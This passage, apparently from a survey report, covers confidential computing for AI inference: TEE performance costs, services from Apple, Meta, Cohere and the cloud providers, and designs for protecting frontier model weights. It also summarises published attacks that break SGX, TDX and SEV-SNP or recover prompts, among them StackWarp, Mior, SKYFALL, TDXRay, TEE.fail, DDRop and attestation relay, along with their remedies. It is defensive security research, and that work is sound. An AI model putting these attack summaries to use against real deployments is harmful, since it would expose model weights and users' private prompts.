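| Asad and Grunseid, patched | B200, four or eight | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 1.5% or about 3% |
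| Asad and Grunseid, unpatched | B200, one | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, one | Llama2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, one | Mistral-7B; Qwen3-30B | 15%; 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200, one | Llama 3.1 8B | 35–63% |

The table divides the gap by the unprotected speed, as the other studies do. Wang and colleagues divide it by the protected speed, so they report 17.7% and 21.1%. They also found that protection made users wait 22 to 28% longer for the first token and lowered the larger model's limit from about 40 simultaneous requests to 32.

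These results are more consistent than they look. Schambach and colleagues ran a small model on a fast GPU in batches of 1 to 64 requests, and the loss was smallest with large batches, as a fixed overhead per launch would produce. But the lowest figures come from companies that sell the technology, and those figures depend on recent software patches. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity on a single H100, a safer starting point than 3%, and then measuring the real workload.

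A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor and lost 5.5 to 10.7% of throughput compared with the bare machine. For small batches, confidential GPUs cost up to twice as much per token as the processor, but the processor's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128 or with longer prompts. Models too large for one processor socket ran much less efficiently.

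### Services that already work this way

Several companies now offer inference in TEEs. The rows for Apple and Meta follow the companies' own descriptions, *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) and *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). The Cohere row follows *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), a news report based on an interview with the company.

| Service | Hardware | Who is shut out | What an outsider can verify |
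|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own servers and chips | Apple's staff, including administrators | The user's device checks the server's software against a public log; researchers can inspect the published software |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs | Meta and WhatsApp | The user's phone checks the server's software against a log that a third party keeps |
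| Azure confidential GPUs | AMD processor with an H100 | Microsoft, as host | The customer can check the processor and GPU reports |
| Google Cloud confidential GPUs | Intel TDX with an H100 | Google, as host | The customer can check the processor and GPU reports |
| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted tier (September 2026) | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs | Cohere and the cloud company | Attestation reports; Cohere plans to publish the serving code |

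Apple and Meta build the check into the user's device, so it happens automatically. Azure and Google rent out the machine and leave the check to the customer, who also faces the gaps in software verification that ANSSI found.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, makes the broadest promise. It says it cannot read customers' data even though it supplies both the model and the software. Intel's verification service compares each virtual machine with measurements that Cohere has registered. Until Cohere publishes the code, customers have to trust the company not to log their prompts. Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner notes that it is unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts.

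### Proposals for frontier weights

These services mainly reassure the people who send prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a three-component design that a developer could use to protect the weights of its most capable models when they run on someone else's machines.

The inference service consists of a program inside the TEE and a loader outside it. The program inside is a general-purpose model runner with no built-in secrets, and it can communicate outside the TEE only through one defined channel. To get the weights, it creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The key service encrypts the weights' decryption key with that public key, so only this TEE can decrypt it.

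Provisioning involves encrypting the finished weights and choosing where to run the key service. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt everything. A key service on the developer's own machine avoids this but is difficult to build securely. Running the key service inside the TEE keeps the key there permanently, as RAND's SL4 requires, although some current TEEs have no lasting storage for the key. For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

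The third component is the build environment, which produces the program for the TEE. An attacker who controls it can insert code that leaks the weights, and the resulting measurement would look legitimate. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the source code, rebuild the program, and check that the result is identical.

The paper also warns that if a developer retires a flawed program but forgets to revoke its access to the key, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and steal the weights.

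The design doesn't cover training or the links between GPUs, both of which matter for frontier models, and the paper doesn't state that Anthropic runs its models this way. Google came closer to saying so about its own models in April 2025, when it announced Gemini for customers' own data centres on Blackwell machines with confidential computing. That announcement didn't cover the weights in Google's own data centres.

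OPAQUE, another confidential-computing company, has tried to standardize key release. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the company's Weight Custody Manifest, which lets a developer list the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt the weights. The machine first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. Its attestation must tie together that challenge, the measurement of the running program and a key for the reply, so that an attacker can't reuse an old report. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

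The public demonstration tests much less than this. It runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on a real H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but a developer would need to repeat that on its own hardware. Even then, the broker cannot distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a key an attacker has extracted from a chip.

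### Shared training and compliance checks

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners, who send only model updates to a central server. Those updates can still reveal the data, so designs such as Mo and colleagues' PPFL (2022) run both the local training and the server's averaging inside TEEs. Gu and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to make this kind of joint training practical for parties who distrust one another.

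Attestation might also help a regulator check how a company uses its chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights during training, which an inspector could compare with the developer's account of the run. The company being checked owns the chips and can take them apart, so the scheme would need to protect against physical attacks, which chipmakers currently treat as out of scope.

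## How the protection has been broken, and what each break requires

Researchers have broken SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, the server TEEs that most confidential AI services depend on. Some of the attacks require only the control over host software that a malicious administrator already has. Others require physical access to the machine, or a position on the network between client and server. None of them defeats the protection inside an NVIDIA GPU, but breaking into the virtual machine that uses the GPU exposes the weights and prompts.

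### Control of the host's software

Foreshadow (2018), by Jo Van Bulck and colleagues, is the classic break of SGX. Intel processors ran some instructions before checking whether the program had permission to read the data. This left traces that let a malicious operating system recover an enclave's contents from the processor's cache. The researchers extracted the keys that signed SGX attestations, so they could forge reports. Intel fixed the flaw with new microcode, the updatable code inside a processor, and redesigned later chips. CLKSCREW (2017) broke Arm TrustZone from software by pushing a phone chip's clock and voltage beyond safe limits until the resulting errors revealed an encryption key.

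Three attacks made public in 2026 gave hosts similar power over AMD SEV-SNP. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) exploits simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two threads at once. The threads share an undocumented setting that affects how the core tracks the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps temporary data and the addresses it should return to. A malicious host on one thread can use the setting to shift where a virtual machine on the other thread looks for its stack. This makes the virtual machine act on the wrong values, even though the host never reads the encrypted memory.

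Zhang and colleagues used this to recover a private RSA key, log in without a password and take over the guest system in two ways. An attacker with that much control can copy the decrypted weights and read every prompt. The attestation would still look correct because it covers only the launch. SecurityWeek considers real-world use unlikely because it would take a rogue employee or a sophisticated intruder in the cloud company's systems, though SEV-SNP is supposed to stop both.

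StackWarp affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. According to OffSeq's *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*, AMD released microcode fixes in mid and late 2025 and scheduled further platform firmware for April 2026. Operators can also switch off simultaneous multithreading, which reduces throughput.

In *Mior* (2026), a team at ETH Zurich attacked SEV-SNP while the server was starting, when a security co-processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. The team rerouted the co-processor's writes to a device they controlled. The co-processor's checks still passed, but part of the real table stayed blank, including the entry that protects the table itself, so the hypervisor could rewrite the protections.

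The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two tests. In one, the team turned on debugging for a virtual machine that had it disabled, then read and changed its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In the other, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so its signed reports described the harmless software. The second result is more serious for a model owner because the owner's key broker would accept such a report and send the attacker the key to the weights.

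Mior requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. A cloud company controls both, and AMD explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted in its threat model. The researchers tested one Zen 5 chip and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers the platform update in December.

Two earlier attacks by some of the same researchers, RMPocalypse (2025) and Fabricked (2026), corrupted the same table. The fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior. More flaws in this start-up process are likely.

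*SKYFALL*, from ETH Zurich and Google, describes an attack that requires only control of the hypervisor. AMD processors use a short hash of a value's address to predict where it sits in the cache. Two addresses can share a hash, so an attacker's read can briefly pick up data that belongs to a virtual machine. AMD's existing protections against an earlier family of such leaks missed one case. If the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of the machine's saved state stays in the cache.

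The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key. They made the test easier by changing the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could reach the same moment by stepping through the program. Registers hold very little compared with a model's weights, but a thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only the key to decrypt them. AMD lists microcode dated August 12, 2026, and planned to deliver platform firmware in November.

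### Watching without interfering

A host can also recover prompts without reading or changing protected memory. Because the host manages the virtual machine's memory and shares the processor's caches with it, it can work out which memory locations the virtual machine uses. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, in *TDXRay* (2026), used this on Intel TDX to spy on tokenization, which splits a prompt into tokens and looks up a number for each.

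The lookup table usually stays at the same addresses until the server program restarts. Suppose one list in the table contains "PAINT" followed by "Hello". To find "Hello", the tokenizer visits both entries and stops at the second. A host that knows where the entries are sees where the tokenizer stopped and learns the word, even though the memory is encrypted.

In the tests, locating the entries took about six hours. After that, the host needed to observe each prompt only once. The tests used 500 ordinary questions and 500 invented personal profiles, on two models with 1 billion parameters each.

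| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of recovered questions to the originals | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Profiles that leaked full credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles that leaked the Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The victim program ran on a virtual machine with a single processor core, and a busy commercial server may be harder to spy on. The model also ran on the processor, but running it on a confidential GPU would not have helped, because tokenization normally stays on the processor. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights, and most fine-tuned models keep the vocabulary of the public model they started from.

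*TDXRay* (2026) reports that Intel says software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following the company's guidance on side channels. It also reports that AMD considers the techniques known and out of scope for SEV-SNP, and gives developers similar advice. Both companies leave prevention to whoever writes the tokenizer. AMD's customers have the same problem, since *SNPeek* (2025) provides tools for measuring side-channel leakage on SEV-SNP.

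The general remedy is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which shuffles and disguises memory accesses so that their addresses reveal nothing about the data. Hornetz and colleagues found that an oblivious table made lookups 52 to 369 times slower. They considered this acceptable for short prompts because each lookup still took microseconds. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *OTRO*. In their tests, a standard ORAM design tripled the average wait for the first token.

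OTRO uses an older, simpler design called square-root ORAM. It stores the table in a secret random order and keeps recently used entries in a small cache, which it scans in full on every lookup. A repeated lookup fetches a dummy entry, so the host never sees the same location used twice for the same token. But the table needs a slow reshuffle after a limited number of lookups.

Tokenizer tables never change while the model runs, so OTRO can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle the used ones in the background. It also tokenizes the next part of a long prompt while the GPU processes the previous part. In tests on a TDX virtual machine with an H100, Llama, Qwen and the larger Gemma model produced their first token as quickly with OTRO as with an unprotected tokenizer at typical prompt lengths. The host can still see the prompt's length, but the service can make this less precise by grouping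 requests into size ranges.

Side channels can also expose information about models and conversations. Hornetz and colleagues cite DeepCache, which reconstructed a neural network's architecture, but not its weights, from the way its code used the processor's cache. They also cite work by Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr showing that someone watching only network traffic can sometimes infer a conversation's topic from the timing of a chatbot's replies.

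### Access to the memory modules

Early SGX chips encrypted the same value differently each time and checked that memory returned the latest value written, a guarantee called freshness. Intel gave up both properties to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, and the memory encryption in AMD SEV-SNP also lacks them. An attacker with an interposer, a circuit placed between a memory module and its slot, can exploit the lack of either property.

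One gap lets an eavesdropper recognise repeated values. If 0 always encrypts to the same string at a particular address, anyone who has seen that string can tell when the processor writes 0 there again. The other gap lets an attacker put old data back, since the processor will decrypt it without detecting that it is out of date.

Two attacks from 2025 targeted DDR4, the older generation of server memory. WireTap monitored memory traffic and extracted an SGX attestation key. Battering RAM used an interposer costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses, which broke the protection of both SGX and SEV-SNP.

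In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the eavesdropping to DDR5 memory, which current servers use. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. They extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's attestations, even though the server's firmware was fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for SGX or TDX software that was running outside any TEE.

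Attackers could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. In one demonstration, a language model service passed NVIDIA's check while running without protection. The GPU's report was genuine, but nothing reliable tied it to the machine that presented it. A model owner who trusted those two reports would have released the weights to an unprotected computer.

On AMD's Zen 5 chips, the researchers used the same equipment to recover signing keys from a confidential virtual machine. AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor did not prevent this because it does not cover the wires to the memory modules. Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change the encryption engine in current chips.

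*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of freshness protection on DDR5. It uses an interposer, built from $159 of parts, to make a memory module discard selected writes. The processor does not detect this and then reads the old value as if it were the new one.

On Intel TDX, the researchers discarded the writes that should have cleared a new page table, the map from a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. The table kept contents they had prepared, which gave their own virtual machine access to any address on the server. They switched a victim virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original settings, so its attestation showed nothing unusual. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. TDX's optional stronger integrity mode prevents the debug attack but not the forged measurement.

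DDRop is harder to detect than TEE.fail. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, while DDRop's runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker must also control the host software, but needs only one brief visit to the machine.

### Whether physical attacks should count

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. It gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to an attack that makes two addresses lead to the same memory. AMD has made at least one exception, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which lists December 2025 updates, offered as an extra layer of defence, for a flaw that also requires physical access to exploit.

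De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that customers buy confidential computing for protection from the cloud provider itself. They point out that a technician or contractor could install an interposer, a supplier could add one before delivery, and a government could compel access. Chuang and colleagues add that some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is.

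The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a company that rents from a large cloud provider and mainly fears a remote intruder or a single dishonest administrator. It is much less helpful to a developer who installs its model in a customer's data centre, where the customer has physical access to the server for as long as it likes.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

A client can check a genuine TEE and still send its data to an attacker. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) examines services that exchange attestations while setting up TLS, the standard encrypted connection on the web. Such a service has to tie the attestation to that particular connection. A draft Sardar submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, lists Meta's Private Processing among the systems that do this with a random number from the client.

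An attacker between the two can pass the number to a genuine TEE and relay its report to the client. The client then accepts the report and encrypts its prompt for the attacker's machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), Sardar's team analysed seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented relaying. The affected products include Meta's service and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The associated vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity.

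Some of the seven are harder to exploit than this suggests. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. Sardar notes that a bug could leak this key, or someone outside the TEE may have it because they installed it.

The security company Trail of Bits had already audited Meta's service and found a related problem, described in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The reports originally contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client, so an attacker who compromised a TEE once could have reused its report and connection keys indefinitely. The audit did not use formal methods, which check the whole protocol mathematically, and Sardar still lists Meta's design as vulnerable to relaying after the audit.

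Cocos AI, another affected developer, published a detailed technical response to the finding, *TLS and TEEs*. Meta updated its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, on October 20, 2026, but no separate public reply is known. Sardar concludes that attestation during connection set-up is unsuitable for a standard. The natural alternative is to attest after set-up and tie the attestation report to secrets that only the two ends of the finished connection share.

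### What a deployer can do

Installing updates is the main remedy for StackWarp, Mior and SKYFALL, but an update protects a remote client only if the client rejects machines that lack it. WhatsApp's client does this for Meta's service. According to Trail of Bits, the client reads the server's patch level from data signed by AMD, which compromised firmware cannot forge, and compares it with minimum values in the client's source code. Someone has to keep those values current. A key broker that still accepts firmware from July 2026 could release weights to a machine vulnerable to Mior.

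Version checks do not help against TEE.fail, which extracted a key from a fully updated machine. Defending against physical attacks requires the guards and logged entry that RAND includes in SL4, and inspection of the memory slots on delivery and after maintenance.

A key broker can also keep a list of individual processors in buildings it trusts and refuse all others. It would then reject a report signed with a key from an attacker's own server. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain services are adopting such lists, or checks that a machine is in a known cloud. The list should pair each processor with its GPUs, because TEE.fail succeeded with a GPU report from another computer. The list offers no protection if someone extracts a key from a listed machine.

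Developers can remove many side channels by writing code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets, as OTRO does for tokenization. Hornetz and colleagues also suggest monitoring page faults and cache misses inside the virtual machine, because their attack raises both. Neither measure stops someone from reading the memory wires. Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from the AMD machine even though the OpenSSL routine they attacked was already written to avoid timing leaks, because the encrypted values revealed the keys.

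| Attack | What the attacker needs | What researchers obtained | Remedy as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (SGX) | Host operating system | Enclave secrets and attestation keys | Microcode; newer chips |
| StackWarp (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor, with multithreading on | Control inside the virtual machine | Microcode from 2025; multithreading off |
| Mior (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | Memory contents; forged reports | Firmware of August 12; platform update planned for December |
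| SKYFALL (SEV-SNP) | Hypervisor | Register contents, including a disk key | Microcode of August 12; platform update planned for November |
| TDXRay (TDX) | Hypervisor | Prompts | Oblivious tokenizer |
| WireTap (SGX, DDR4) | Host software and an interposer | An attestation key | Physical security; list of known machines |
| Battering RAM (SGX and SEV-SNP, DDR4) | Host software and an interposer | Access to protected memory | Physical security |
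| TEE.fail (SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5) | Host software and an interposer | Intel attestation keys; signing keys on AMD | Physical security; list of known machines |
| DDRop (TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP, DDR5) | Host software and one brief visit | On TDX, memory contents and forged reports | Physical security; restoring freshness needs new hardware |
| Relay (attested TLS) | A position between client and server; in some designs, the server's private key | A trusted connection to the wrong machine | Attestation after connection set-up |
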